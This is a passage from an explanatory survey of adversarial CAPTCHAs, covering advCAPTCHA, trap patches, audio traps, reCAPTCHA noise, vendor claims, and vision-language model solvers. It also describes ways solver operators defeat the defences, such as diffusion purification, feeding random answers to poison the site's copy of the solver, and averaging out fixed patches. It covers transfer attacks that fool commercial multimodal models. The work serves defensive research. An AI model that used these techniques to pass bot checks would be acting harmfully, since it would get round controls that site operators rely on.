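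In the DeepCAPTCHA tests, a committee of retrained networks failed on nearly all photographs with fresh noise, which supports the same conclusion. But those networks had the same design and much of the same training, which is close to the worst case for a committee. Networks trained on different data, or on differently cleaned copies of the image, should share fewer mistakes.

An operator can also use an adversarially trained network, but the gains vary widely. Training on ordinary fast-gradient examples did little for most networks against Robust Text CAPTCHA, while LeNet gained much more on aCAPTCHA from training on the kinds of noise that scheme uses. Training on a scheme's own noise seems to help more than building general resistance to noise.

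Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on clean images. In the toy model, the safest response to noise that can change at any time is to give the weak features a weight of 0. The perturbed image then scores 0.75 from the strong feature alone, whatever the site does to the weak ones. But suppose the strong feature is missing from 10% of characters, perhaps because a line covers it. The original model could still read these characters from the weak features, but the new one has to guess. Accuracy on clean characters falls from 100% to about 90%, and the success rate on four-character strings falls from 100% to about 66%.

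This would be a serious loss for most uses of image recognition, but a solver's operator can accept it because even a success rate of a few per cent is enough to break a scheme. A network that reads 60% of characters, with or without noise, solves about 13% of four-character strings. An operator would prefer it to a network that reads every clean character but only 20% of perturbed ones, because the second network solves only 0.16% of the perturbed strings that the site sends.

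## Live use from 2019: advCAPTCHA and commercial services

In most tests of adversarial CAPTCHAs, researchers chose both the noise and the solver. *Text Captcha Is Dead?* (2020) describes advCAPTCHA, a system that faced real attackers. Its developers, who include Chenghui Shi, first author of *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, deployed it on an international online platform with nearly a billion users. They say no earlier adversarial CAPTCHA had reached practical use.

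The platform already had a risk analysis system that scored how suspicious each user looked. The developers used it to pick out potential attackers and showed them the perturbed text challenges.

### Copying the solver from its answers

A site can't query an attacker's solver directly, but attackers send in answers anyway. Each answer from a bot shows what its solver read in one image, which makes it as useful as a query to a model the site can't reach. The risk scores separate these answers from those of ordinary visitors. advCAPTCHA uses them in a cycle of four steps:

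1. The site trains a substitute model to read its text challenges.
2. It computes a perturbation that makes the substitute misread a challenge.
3. It shows the perturbed challenge to a suspected attacker and stores the answer.
4. It fine-tunes the substitute on the stored answers, so that the substitute makes more of the solver's mistakes, and returns to step 2.

A site can confine the perturbation in step 2 to part of the image with a mask. The perturbed image is then

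x′ = x + M ⊙ δ.

Here x is the clean image, δ is the noise, M is a mask with one number per pixel, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel keeps its original brightness where M is 0 and gets the full noise where M is 1. The site chooses δ, within its perturbation budget ε, to raise the substitute's loss J(θ, x′, y), where θ is the substitute's weights and y is the correct text. For example, the site could leave the blank background unchanged, since thresholding would remove most of the noise there anyway, and concentrate the noise on the strokes of the letters.

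The fine-tuning in step 4 can use an objective with two parts:

L(θ) = Σ_A J(θ, x′, a) + λ · Σ_D J(θ, x, y).

The first sum runs over A, the set of perturbed images that attackers have answered, and a is the attacker's answer, right or wrong. The second sum runs over D, a set of challenges with their correct answers, and λ sets its weight. Suppose an image shows 7K2M and a bot answers 1K2M. The first sum falls when the substitute network also outputs 1K2M. The second sum keeps the substitute able to recognise characters. Without it, the network could memorise a small set of odd answers and lose that ability, and noise computed on it would probably not transfer well.

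Papernot and colleagues could query their remote network for as many labels as it would return. A CAPTCHA site can choose the images, but the attackers decide how many to answer.

The cycle also depends on accurate risk scores. If the system mistakes a person for an attacker and the person reads 7K2M correctly, the substitute is trained on an answer that no solver gave. An operator who knew about the cycle could also supply false answers on purpose. A bot that fails most of its challenges loses little by sending random letters whenever its solver is unsure, and each random answer would make the substitute a slightly worse copy of the solver.

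### Results on the live website

In a large-scale online study, advCAPTCHA significantly reduced attackers' success rate. This is stronger evidence than most laboratory tests provide, because the attackers used their own solvers. But a large reduction can still leave a high success rate. If a solver's rate fell from 80% to 20%, for example, it would still far exceed the 1.5% that Osadchy and colleagues allowed when they designed DeepCAPTCHA.

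The site aimed the perturbed challenges at suspected attackers, so most people probably never had to solve one. Any extra difficulty fell on innocent visitors who came under suspicion, perhaps because they shared a network with a bot.

A live result like this also depends on how accurately the risk system identifies attackers. An operator who imitated ordinary visitors well enough would not have received the perturbed challenges and may also have had a better solver, so the noise could look more effective than it was. It could also look less effective against programs than it was if some of the suspected attackers used human solving services, because the workers would have read most of the perturbed text.

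### Keeping up with changing solvers

The developers designed advCAPTCHA to adapt as attackers' models change. When an attacker retrains a solver, the new solver makes different mistakes, and its answers bring the substitute model closer to it.

The site can only react after retraining has happened, though. The first sign would be a rise in suspected attackers' success, and the site would then have to collect enough of their new answers before it could respond, a delay that benefits the operator.

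Copying should work best when there is only one solver to copy. Different solvers make different mistakes, so a single substitute trained on all their answers may not closely resemble any of them. *Seeing Through the Mask* (2024) dismisses adversarial images for detecting bots because the noise is often tailored to a specific model, but advCAPTCHA tailors its noise on purpose. A site could perhaps keep a separate substitute for each group of attackers if its risk system could tell the groups apart.

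### Wrong answers as a sign of a bot

When a solver fails a challenge, its operator can try again. But a mistake that people rarely make may reveal that the visitor is a program. An answer with the wrong number of characters could be such a mistake.

A solver that reads text as a sequence has to work out how many characters there are, and noise can make it miscount. For example, the solver that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2019 reads the tokens "7 7 – 7 – 2 2 – – k k –", where "–" marks a blank, as "772k". If noise changes the first blank into a 7, all the sevens merge and the answer becomes "72k". Few people would make this mistake on a clear image, because they can see how many characters it contains.

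A site could trust this signal more if a larger share of its visitors were bots. Suppose that half of all bots and 1% of people give an answer of the wrong length, and that 100 of 1,000 visitors are bots. The test then flags about 50 bots and 9 people, so 85% of the flagged visitors are bots. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bots, it flags about 5 bots and 10 people, so most of the flagged visitors are people. Risk scores would help by raising the share of bots among visitors who see the challenge. A second test would also help. If errors were independent, 25% of bots and 0.01% of people would give the wrong length both times.

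Solver operators can easily evade this test if every challenge has the same number of characters. Their program can count the characters before submitting an answer and request a new image if the number is wrong. The site could respond by varying the length of its strings or by treating frequent requests for new images as suspicious.

A site can also expose a bot by choosing its wrong answer in advance. Ying, Luo and colleagues (2020) presented a patch that a site can add to any text CAPTCHA in *Superman Powered by Kryptonite*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The patch makes the solver read "D3G6" whatever the real text is, so a visitor who types D3G6 when the image shows different text is almost certainly a program. The patch still works after the solver converts the image to greyscale and filters it. The site computes the patch only once, which avoids the slow search for new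 noise in every image.

A fixed patch is also easy to study. If the site adds the same pattern to every challenge, an operator can average many challenges so that the letters blur together and the pattern stands out. The operator can then subtract the pattern, or program the bot never to answer D3G6. A site would therefore have to change the patch and its preset answer regularly.

Ying and colleagues combined the patch with ordinary adversarial noise designed to survive filtering. To compute this noise without access to the solver's weights, their program estimates the gradient by making many small random changes to an image, filtering each version, and recording how the solver's output probabilities change. The site therefore needs a copy of the solver that it can run as often as it likes. The speakers also proposed solvers with a hidden trigger, which return D3G6 whenever the site puts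 the trigger in the picture. This could only catch operators who use the doctored solver. One of the speakers, Jimmy Su, led the security research centre of the Chinese e-commerce company JD.com, but the speakers presented the work as research, not as a system JD.com was using.

Audio CAPTCHAs, which sites offer to people who can't see the pictures, can carry a similar trap. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *AdvCAPTCHA*, present a system that shares its name with the text system but has no connection to it. One version, Volcano, combines two recordings for each digit:

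1. For the digit that people should hear, the program splits the recording into short stretches and breaks each into frequencies. It removes the weaker frequencies, raising the cut-off until a speech recogniser returns no text at all.
2. For the digit that only machines should hear, the program turns down the volume of a clean recording as far as it can while the recogniser still transcribes it. It discards recordings that remain too loud.
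3. It joins the two, so that a person hears "3", for example, while a speech recogniser returns "5".

A trap has to produce one particular wrong answer in a recogniser the site doesn't control, and noise computed to produce a chosen answer in one recogniser seldom works on another. Lee and colleagues found that lowering the volume transferred much better between recognisers than distorting the sound. They report that their method identified around 99% of attempts made with commercial speech recognition services.

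Lee and colleagues call those services low-resourced attackers, meaning that they use a ready-made recogniser without modifying it. An operator who knew about the trap could remove all very quiet sounds before recognition. The bot would then no longer give the preset answer, but it would still have trouble with the digit meant for people, which the recogniser can't detect. The estimated success rates of commercial recognisers on the three versions of the audio system were 0.22%, 31.91% and 61.19%, compared with 70.10% on a conventional audio CAPTCHA. In a study with 121 sighted people and 11 people with visual impairments, the new versions were less usable overall than the conventional one, and at best about as usable.

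None of these traps catches a human solving service, because its workers see and hear what ordinary visitors do.

### The guess about reCAPTCHA

In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, visitors pick out the squares of a picture that contain an object such as a bus or a fire hydrant. Several outsiders have suspected that some of the pictures contain adversarial noise. In *I'm Not a Human*, a conference talk about breaking reCAPTCHA, Sivakorn (2016) listed adversarial images among the possible countermeasures, along with account requirements and IP address checks.

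In November 2018, Stephen Balaban of the computing company Lambda failed three reCAPTCHA challenges in a row and noticed an odd texture in the pictures. He tried one of them on the online demonstration of Clarifai, an image recognition service, and described the result in *Google is probably using Adversarial Noise for reCAPTCHA* (Balaban, 2018). Clarifai labelled a car "nature" or "old" with high confidence, although it recognised a car in a clean picture.

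A single picture is weak evidence, and Balaban proposed a proper test that would compare 100 clean reCAPTCHA pictures, 100 with the strange noise, and the clean ones again with random noise added. Random noise should make a network somewhat less accurate and less confident, while adversarial noise should make it confidently wrong. The post gives no results from such a test.

Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, estimated the noise in 1,048 challenge pictures that their solver had tried to answer. The noise was very low in 928 of them, but 52, or 5%, looked extremely noisy and distorted. From these 52 pictures, they cut out the 172 squares that contained the target object and sent them to four commercial recognition services.

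| Service | Named the target | Other acceptable label | No label | Wrong labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 31 | 68 | 32 | 41 |
| Microsoft Azure | 19 | 82 | 9 | 62 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 70 | 58 | 0 | 44 |
| Clarifai | 27 | 71 | 0 | 74 |

Many of the wrong labels had a confidence of over 90%, which Hossen and colleagues consider a strong sign of adversarial noise. They suspect that reCAPTCHA mixes adversarial noise with random noise. But they did not have the clean originals, and they did not run the comparison Balaban had proposed, with random noise of the same strength on clean pictures. The squares often show only part of an object, and the same four services had solved only 19 to 47% of ordinary live challenges, so the noise probably did not cause all of their errors here.

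Google does not confirm in any of these accounts that reCAPTCHA uses adversarial noise, so this remains a suspicion held by outsiders. Hossen and colleagues say they could not verify the nature of the noise because reCAPTCHA's code and data are not public. They told Google about their solver in August 2019 and by March 2020 had seen no change that would have stopped it.

Whatever the noise was, it did not protect the pictures well. Hossen and colleagues tested an object detector, a network that marks where each object is in a picture, on the 52 noisy pictures. It found 114 of the 203 target objects, or 56%. After they retrained it on pictures with added random noise, blur and changes of brightness, it found 149. After further training on 500 noisy pictures from reCAPTCHA itself, it found 167, or 82%. The retraining also raised the number of false identifications from 1 to 13.

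Adding ordinary random noise and blur to the training pictures was enough to recover 35 of the 89 missed objects, without a single example of the noise reCAPTCHA used. Hossen and colleagues suggest that Google had aimed its noise at image classifiers, since all earlier published attacks on reCAPTCHA used them, and that their detector suffered less because it was a different kind of model. The noisy pictures were rare, so they had little effect on the solver's overall results. The solver broke 83.25% of the live challenges it attempted.

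Hossen and colleagues saw noisy images much more often when they controlled their browser with Selenium, a common automation tool that reCAPTCHA detected. reCAPTCHA seems to have reserved its hardest images for suspicious visitors, much as advCAPTCHA did.

### What companies say about adversarial noise

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, describes its use of adversarial perturbations in an undated blog post. The company says it computes them on an ensemble of models, using a fast gradient method or an optimisation method, so that they transfer to the models attackers use. It concedes that attackers can collect the perturbed images and train on them. It therefore repeatedly trains its own models on perturbed images and computes new noise against the retrained models, which makes the noise stronger in each round.

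Unlike advCAPTCHA's cycle, Arkose Labs' does not use attackers' answers. The company retrains its models as it expects an attacker to, and the new noise works only if real attackers retrain in a similar way. Arkose Labs can also add only as much noise as people can tolerate and still recognise the content, and its post includes no measurements with people.

The post's example is a puzzle in which the visitor looks for pictures of hands showing four fingers in total. In the company's own tests, an automated attack solved about 3% of the puzzles with perturbed images, compared with 8% for the old, unperturbed set. The company worried that attackers might easily learn small perturbations, but it reports that models had to relearn the images even when the pixel changes were minor.

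A later test produced a much larger difference. Arkose Labs' *Beyond CAPTCHA* (2024) describes challenges with changes that people can't see but that alter how a model interprets the picture. The company ran a controlled comparison using a simple visual challenge that it knew bots could solve. The traffic came from a known solver on a gaming customer's account-update pages, such as those for password resets. Over 92% of the bots solved the unaltered image and less than 1% solved the altered one.

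This very steep fall took place on a live service, but it concerns a single solver at one customer, and Arkose Labs gives neither the number of attempts nor the length of the test. A solver is at its weakest when a kind of image is new to it, and the company does not report what happened after the operator had time to respond. It says its goal is to make it more expensive for attackers to maintain and update their models, which is more modest than stopping them for good. The post mentions satisfied users, citing a newspaper article, but gives no human success rate for the altered images.

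Companies do not always use "adversarial noise" in its technical sense. *CAPTCHA Hacking Landscape in 2023*, by the CAPTCHA provider GeeTest, lists "adversarial noise injection" among the features of a secure CAPTCHA, but explains it as adding random noise to distort images. A customer could easily expect noise computed against a model, which misleads a network with much smaller changes than random noise does. A company's claim to use adversarial noise is therefore hard to assess unless the company also says how it computes the noise.

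By 2026, GeeTest no longer relied on images that machines can't read. Its *Stop AI Attacks in 2026* argues that a challenge should also be hard, slow and expensive for a program to complete. GeeTest's product draws moving shapes in the visitor's browser from instructions that the server generates each time, and asks for several actions in the right order. It still uses afterimages and changing shapes to confuse models that analyse single frames, but the post does not say that GeeTest computes these effects against a neural network. GeeTest reports that attacks on one customer's platform fell by 55% after it introduced the product there on 24 December 2025. This figure counts attempted attacks, not the share that succeeded, so part of the drop may come from attackers moving to easier websites.

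## Pretrained models and the newest proposals, 2022 to 2026

In 2020, an operator usually had to train a network to solve a new kind of CAPTCHA, even if a few hundred labelled images were enough. Since about 2022, operators have increasingly been able to start from large models pretrained on huge, general collections of images and text. A diffusion model can clean a perturbed image without training on the site's noise, and a vision-language model can often answer a challenge from its written instructions alone. Designers of adversarial CAPTCHAs have since tried pictures generated from scratch, visual illusions, and smaller perturbations with better-chosen targets.

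### Cleaning an image by adding noise to it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise from pictures. It can draw a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The 2022 paper *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* applies such a model to adversarial images. A solver's operator could use it as follows:

1. The operator takes the perturbed image x′ = x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ is the site's noise. Pixel values run from −1 to 1.
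2. The operator's program adds random noise z: xₜ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z. The number a sets the noise level. At a = 1 the image stays as it was, and at a = 0 only random noise remains.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, each time estimating a slightly cleaner image from the current one.
4. The solver reads the result.

The random noise overwhelms the adversarial noise, and the model then restores what clean pictures normally contain. The model learned from clean pictures, so nothing in its training leads it to rebuild δ. The operator therefore doesn't need the pairs of clean and perturbed images that earlier cleaners depended on.

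The hard part is choosing the noise level. Suppose the site changes each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.03 on this scale. At a = 0.9, the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times the size of the adversarial noise. The contrast between a black stroke and a white background shrinks only from 2 to 1.9, so the letter stays readable. At a = 0.99, the random noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and adversarial noise coordinated across thousands of pixels may partly remain. At a = 0.1, the contrast drops to 0.63 while the standard deviation of the random noise rises to 0.95. Thin strokes then disappear, and the model may draw a different letter. The operator can test several noise levels on challenges with known answers to look for the lowest one that still removes the adversarial noise.

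Stronger perturbations take more random noise to remove. Robust Text CAPTCHA allows changes of up to 0.2 on this scale, so at a = 0.9 the random noise would be less than twice as large as the adversarial noise. Its ghost letters would probably be even harder to remove, because they look like faint real strokes and a model trained on letters may well restore them.

Purification is slower than filtering because the model has to process the image many times. It also gives a slightly different result on each run, so an operator can clean the same challenge several times and submit the most common answer.

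A site that knew the operator's diffusion model could compute noise that survives purification. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a method called DiffAttack that gets past purification. A real site would have to guess both the model and the noise level used in purification. It is less certain how well purification works on CAPTCHAs. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues list image restoration among the threats to adversarial CAPTCHAs, but one of the clearest results they describe is from a neighbouring field, where purification weakened a perturbation meant to stop image generators from copying a person's likeness.

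### Vision-language models on clean challenges

A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, and the language model generates a text answer from those vectors and a written question. An operator can send the model a screenshot of a CAPTCHA and the instructions on the page.

Most measurements use challenges without adversarial noise. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 30 examples of each of 11 kinds of CAPTCHA. Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented Halligan, a solver that uses GPT-4o to search through possible actions until one fits the instructions, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 378 challenges of 18 kinds from Open CaptchaWorld, a public collection. Salman and Bicakci tested their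 own solver on the live demonstration page of Google's reCAPTCHA v2. The table takes Halligan's results from their paper.

| Solver | Clean challenges | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Ding and colleagues) | 11 kinds, 30 of each | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 (Wang and colleagues) | 378, of 18 kinds | 59.4% |
| Halligan, with GPT-4o | 26 kinds | 60.7% |
| Detector with a vision-language model (Salman and Bicakci) | 206 live reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles | 87.9% |

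(The solvers did not answer the same challenges.)

Success rates varied widely between kinds of CAPTCHA. GPT-5 solved many recognition tasks, such as picking out an animal, more than 80% of the time. But the seven models averaged under 20% on six kinds of task, which included adding up dice, clicking icons in order and placing a dot at the end of a winding path. In one dice puzzle, GPT-5 explained the rules correctly and added up the panels one by one, but got 92 instead of 69. When Wang and colleagues put two solved examples into the prompt, GPT-5's success at matching rotations rose from 0% to 50%, but its success on four of the six kinds stayed at 0%.

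Wang and colleagues then redesigned the animal task so that it also required precise clicking and counting. The new task contains no adversarial noise, yet the success rate of the best models, which date from 2025, fell from over 95% to 0%. A newer paper, *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses. Its solver writes down every object and its position before choosing an action. It beat an earlier solver by 9.2 to 12.3 percentage points, but exact counting, continuous geometry and steps in a fixed order remained major difficulties for the agents evaluated.

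A few retries make moderate success rates much more dangerous. A model that solves each challenge with probability p passes at least one of three with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 78% for p = 0.4 and 94% for p = 0.6. Price was a weaker argument for switching to these models. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents per success on the easier tasks, while human solving services charge roughly 0.5 to 2 cents per challenge.

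Smaller models avoid such fees. Salman and Bicakci's solver pairs YOLO, a fast network trained on reCAPTCHA pictures, with a vision-language model of 7 billion parameters that anyone can download. YOLO takes 4 milliseconds per square, while the larger model takes 225 milliseconds. The solver uses the larger model only when YOLO's confidence is below 0.70 or when YOLO was not trained to recognize the object, such as a tractor. The solver passed all 100 live sessions. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes an attack on reCAPTCHA that uses two free models, CLIP and OWLv2, without fine-tuning.

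Researchers have also published large collections of challenges for testing or training solvers, such as MCA-Bench and *CaptchaArena* (2026). *CaptchaMind* (2026) adds 16,000 computer-generated challenges of eight kinds, with correct answers and annotated steps, and uses them to train a solver.

These changes make it much harder for a site to choose a substitute model. In 2017, a site could reasonably expect a solver to use an image classifier with a familiar design. Now the solver might use a commercial model from any of several companies, a downloadable model or a small detector, and its operator can switch between them without training anything.

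### How well perturbations transfer to these models

Published work on adversarial CAPTCHAs contains little about such solvers. Of the 16 schemes in Zhang and colleagues' table, 14 were tested only against older image networks or text-recognition programs. The other two, IllusionCAPTCHA and Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, rely on illusions and reasoning rather than noise.

In the most direct test, Salman and Bicakci computed noise on YOLO with ten small gradient steps, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. The noise cut YOLO's accuracy to 0%, but the vision-language model still scored 75.0%, compared with 78.7% on the clean images. An operator who switched from YOLO to this model would therefore have lost less than 5% of the model's correct answers to the noise.

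This shows that noise designed to fool one network can be almost harmless to another. Salman and Bicakci did not test noise designed to fool the vision-language model, so their result does not show that it resists adversarial noise in general. They also kept the changes small and used only one substitute model.

A second model also doesn't help if the program never uses it, which can happen when YOLO is confident in a wrong answer. In one of Salman and Bicakci's experiments, retraining YOLO on perturbed images made it so overconfident that the program passed only 4% of the attacked squares to the larger model. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of every answer, raised the share to between 29% and 46%.

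Halligan's performance dropped more than the 7-billion-parameter model's, but under different disturbances. Salman and Bicakci report that its success rates fell by 15.4 to 49.6 percentage points when its developers added, for example, advertising banners or random noise, which was not computed to mislead a model.

A site could also aim its noise at vision-language models directly. It would not need the weights of a commercial model, because many models use similar vision encoders and some encoders are public. A common approach looks for a perturbation δ that makes the picture resemble a different picture, x*, to several public encoders at once:

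maximise Σₖ cos(Eₖ(x + δ), Eₖ(x*)), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

Eₖ(x) is the vector that encoder k produces for picture x, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) similarly attacks only the encoder, which avoids computing gradients through the whole language model. It leaves transfer between different models to future research.

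Such noise can fool commercial models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing a perturbed photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in the wild. These are selected examples, so they prove that transfer is possible but not how often it happens. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, so its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 combined several substitute models with random changes to the input. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) still described existing methods as having limited transfer to closed models.

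These attacks also aim to change a model's free description of a picture, whereas a CAPTCHA solver has to decide whether a square contains a bus, or which of a few pictures matches. A model that describes a panda as a dog might still pick the panda if the only other choices were a bridge and a boat. On the other hand, these attacks aim for one particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer would be enough for a site.

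### Unsourced Adversarial CAPTCHA: pictures without an original

Du and colleagues use a diffusion model on the site's side. Their system, which they first called Unsourced Adversarial CAPTCHA, draws each adversarial picture from a written description, so the site needs no source photographs and avoids copyright problems. An attacker also can't find the clean original online, because there isn't one. The basic version works like this:

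1. The site enters a class such as "goldfish", and a language model expands it into a sentence, "A goldfish swims in the bowl". Single words had too often produced wrong or unrealistic pictures.
2. A diffusion model starts drawing the picture from random noise. It keeps two linked versions of the unfinished picture, x and y, and uses each to update the other, which reduces the errors that build up when gradients pass back through the drawing process.
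3. After each step, the site nudges both versions towards a wrong class w: x ← x − η∇ℓ(x, w), and the same for y. The loss ℓ measures how far the substitute network is from answering w, and η is the step size.
4. The site merges the two into z = αx + (1 − α)y and continues until the network gives the wrong answer.

This method can change the shape of the fish, the water or the lighting, as long as the result still looks like a goldfish in a bowl, whereas noise added to a photograph has to stay within a small limit.

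For unknown solvers, Du and colleagues average the output probabilities of three substitutes. They also use CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a caption, to keep the picture close to its description. A second term in the loss concerns the class that the networks consider second most likely. (The text describes this as a push towards that class, but the minus sign in the printed formula would push the picture away from it.)

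The system fooled networks outside the group of three on 95.4 to 99.4% of pictures. The text gives over 99% for every combination, but only five of the 20 results for these networks are that high. With ResNet50 as the only substitute, the basic version fooled five other networks on 61.3 to 89.3% of pictures, so the extra substitutes and the second term seem to help a great deal.

The printed algorithm keeps changing the picture until the target network, which is supposed to be unknown, gets it wrong. This requires the site to query the solver after every step, which it could not do in practice. If the experiments followed this procedure, the high success rates are a best case, and pictures made without such checks would probably fool fewer solvers.

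Du and colleagues also tested four defences: a learned purifier, a learned denoiser, random resizing and padding, and a method that averages the network's answers over noisy copies of a picture. Between 95.7% and 100% of the pictures still fooled the network. They did not test purification with a diffusion model, which might do little here because the pictures come from a diffusion model and already resemble the images such a model produces. They also did not retrain any solver on the pictures.

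A more basic problem is that the pictures may not show what they are supposed to show. When a site perturbs a photograph of a goldfish, the original photograph establishes the correct answer. Here, the site generates the picture from a description while steering it towards something else, so the description is the only evidence that it shows a goldfish. If the result looks like a different fish, a network that names that fish is right, but the test would count its answer as a success for the site. Du and colleagues say people cannot distinguish the pictures from clean ones, but they did not test this with people. They used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched their descriptions.

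This choice could weaken the CAPTCHA, because if CLIP finds that a picture fits the words "a goldfish swims in the bowl", a solver that uses CLIP may well get the right answer. *Robot Visions* uses CLIP to classify reCAPTCHA pictures in this way. A good overall match with the description doesn't guarantee that CLIP would rank "goldfish" first. Du and colleagues tested only conventional image classifiers, so they did not measure how well CLIP solves these pictures. An obvious next test would be to add CLIP and a few vision-language models to the list of solvers.

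### IllusionCAPTCHA: hidden pictures instead of noise

Ding and colleagues rejected adversarial noise because they thought it transferred poorly between models and was easy for newer language models to defeat. Their design hides one picture inside another. For example, the trees and shadows of a forest might form the outline of the Eiffel Tower. People usually notice both pictures, but the tested models identified only the forest.

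The site starts with a base picture of a short word, such as "sun", or a famous object. Given a description of a scene, such as "huge forest", a diffusion model draws the scene so that its light and dark areas follow the base picture. The site generates 50 versions and keeps the one least similar to the base picture by a numerical measure, expecting it to be the hardest for a program.

The visitor then chooses among four answers. One names the hidden content, one is the description of the scene, and the other two describe the scene at greater length. The longer answers are meant to attract language models, which tend to prefer detailed descriptions. To encourage that choice, the question asks for the "true and detailed" answer.

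GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly named the hidden content in none of the 30 test images. In the multiple-choice version, they chose the bait answer every time, on both attempts. Of 23 people, 20 passed at the first attempt and two at the second. In Ding and colleagues' earlier survey, only about a third of respondents had solved ordinary CAPTCHAs at the first attempt. People failed mainly because they recognised a television character but didn't know its name.

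With only 30 images, a result of zero is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Both models also date from 2024. Xu and colleagues' definition of adversarial CAPTCHAs covers any method that fools deep models, so it includes illusions. But an illusion depends on a weakness that many models happened to share rather than on the gradients of a particular network, and training could remove that weakness from all of them.

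A more immediate problem is that each challenge has only four possible answers, so a bot that guesses at random passes 25% of the time, far above the 1.5% limit that Osadchy and colleagues used. Requiring a bot to pass three challenges in a row would still let random guessing succeed 1.56% of the time. Requiring four would lower the rate to 0.4%, but if people pass each challenge 87% of the time, only 57% would pass all four.

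A bot designed for these challenges might not need the picture at all, because three of the four answers describe the same scene and the correct one describes something else. Given "huge forest", "a vast forest filled with birds", "a dense forest in the morning light" and "Eiffel Tower", it can choose the odd one out. A bot could also blur or shrink the image, which should remove the leaves and branches and leave the larger shape. Ding and colleagues tested only general prompts, including one that asked the model to reason step by step. They did not test an attacker who knew how the challenges work. A site could fix the first weakness by adding wrong answers that name other plausible hidden objects, although people might then make more mistakes.

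### Litman and Hajaj: less noise and easier targets

Litman and Hajaj went back to perturbed photographs and tried to make the noise less visible. They kept the DeepCAPTCHA loop, which increases the noise until it survives a median filter, but changed how the site computes each step and which wrong class it targets.

Unlike the fast gradient sign method, Litman and Hajaj's precise gradient method moves each pixel by a different amount, depending on how much it matters to the network. Let g be the gradient of the cost of answering the deceiving class d. The site computes

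N = g / max|g|, S = sign(N) − N, x ← x − (ε · N + εₛ · S).

N is 1 or −1 for the most influential pixel and proportionally smaller in magnitude for the others. Used alone, N produces cleaner pictures, but a median filter defeats it more easily. The spread term S therefore adds some noise to the less influential pixels. With ε = 5 and εₛ = 2, for example, a pixel with N = 1 moves by 5, and one with N = 0.1 moves by 5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.3. The sign method would move both by 5. If εₛ equals ε, the formula becomes the sign method. Litman and Hajaj report filter success rates, presumably in per cent, of 14.07 without the spread term, 3.07 with it and 3.97 for the sign method.

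The second change is to how the deceiving class is chosen, which DeepCAPTCHA does at random. In one example, making a network classify a Shetland sheepdog as a sea lion took 175 iterations and strong, visible noise, while making it classify the dog as a hognose snake took only 76 iterations and much weaker noise. Litman and Hajaj propose two ways to find such easier targets. The first uses a table of classes that often appear together in a network's top five predictions, and picks the tenth most frequent partner of the true class. The second, distance-based targeting, ranks all classes by the network's probabilities for each photograph and picks one a fixed number of places below the top, such as ten. Very close classes give tiny, unstable changes, and very distant ones need a lot of noise.

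Replacing the sign method and random targets with the new gradient method and the table of partners reduced L2 distortion by 42 to 49% on all six networks. On EfficientNet-B4, it fell from 67.70 to 35.44. The rank of the target mattered less for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, than for the five convolutional networks. This could become a limitation, since many vision-language models use transformers as their encoders.

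Litman and Hajaj measured distortion numerically and ran no trial with people. A lower L2 distance usually means less visible noise, but the new method concentrates its changes on the parts of the picture the network relies on, and people may rely on the same parts. Noise on a dog's face could bother them more than a larger amount spread over the grass.

Easier targets may also weaken the CAPTCHA. A class that already ranks eleventh needs only a little noise to reach the top, which may leave the true class close behind in second or third place. In a challenge like DeepCAPTCHA's, a bot would then probably still pick the right one of the 12 pictures. Random targets need more noise, but it may push the true class further down. Litman and Hajaj counted the network as fooled once its first guess was wrong, so their results don't show whether easier targets have this weakness.

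Finally, they tested the methods on a MobileNetV2 network that they retrained in five phases, adding 10,000 newly perturbed images each time. After each phase, they measured the average number of iterations needed to fool it.

| Choice of target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.87 | 45.98 | 51.47 | 53 | 62.22 |
| Table of partners | 38 | 33.23 | 39.71 | 45.78 | 44.52 |
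| Distance-based | 21.3 | 24.39 | 23.45 | 23.97 | 23.77 |

Between the first phase and the fifth, the count rose by 45% for random targets but by only 12% for distance-based ones. Litman and Hajaj conclude that distance-based targeting stays efficient as the solver becomes more resistant. Retraining also lowered the network's score on clean photographs from 0.971 to between 0.945 and 0.950 (1 is perfect), a loss that a solver's operator would hardly notice.

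The nearly flat line for distance-based targets may not show the largest change. In the main experiments, fooling the same network before retraining took only about two iterations with distance-based targets and three with random ones. If both experiments counted iterations in the same way, the first phase of retraining alone increased the number needed at least tenfold.

Like DeepCAPTCHA's test with fresh noise, this test assumes that the site has the retrained network and can compute new noise directly on it. It also measures how many iterations the site needs, not how often the solver succeeds. Litman and Hajaj did not report how many of the already issued challenges the retrained network could solve, although a solver's operator would collect and train on those first.

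## Can a perturbation hold against an attacker who retrains? The argument and its tests

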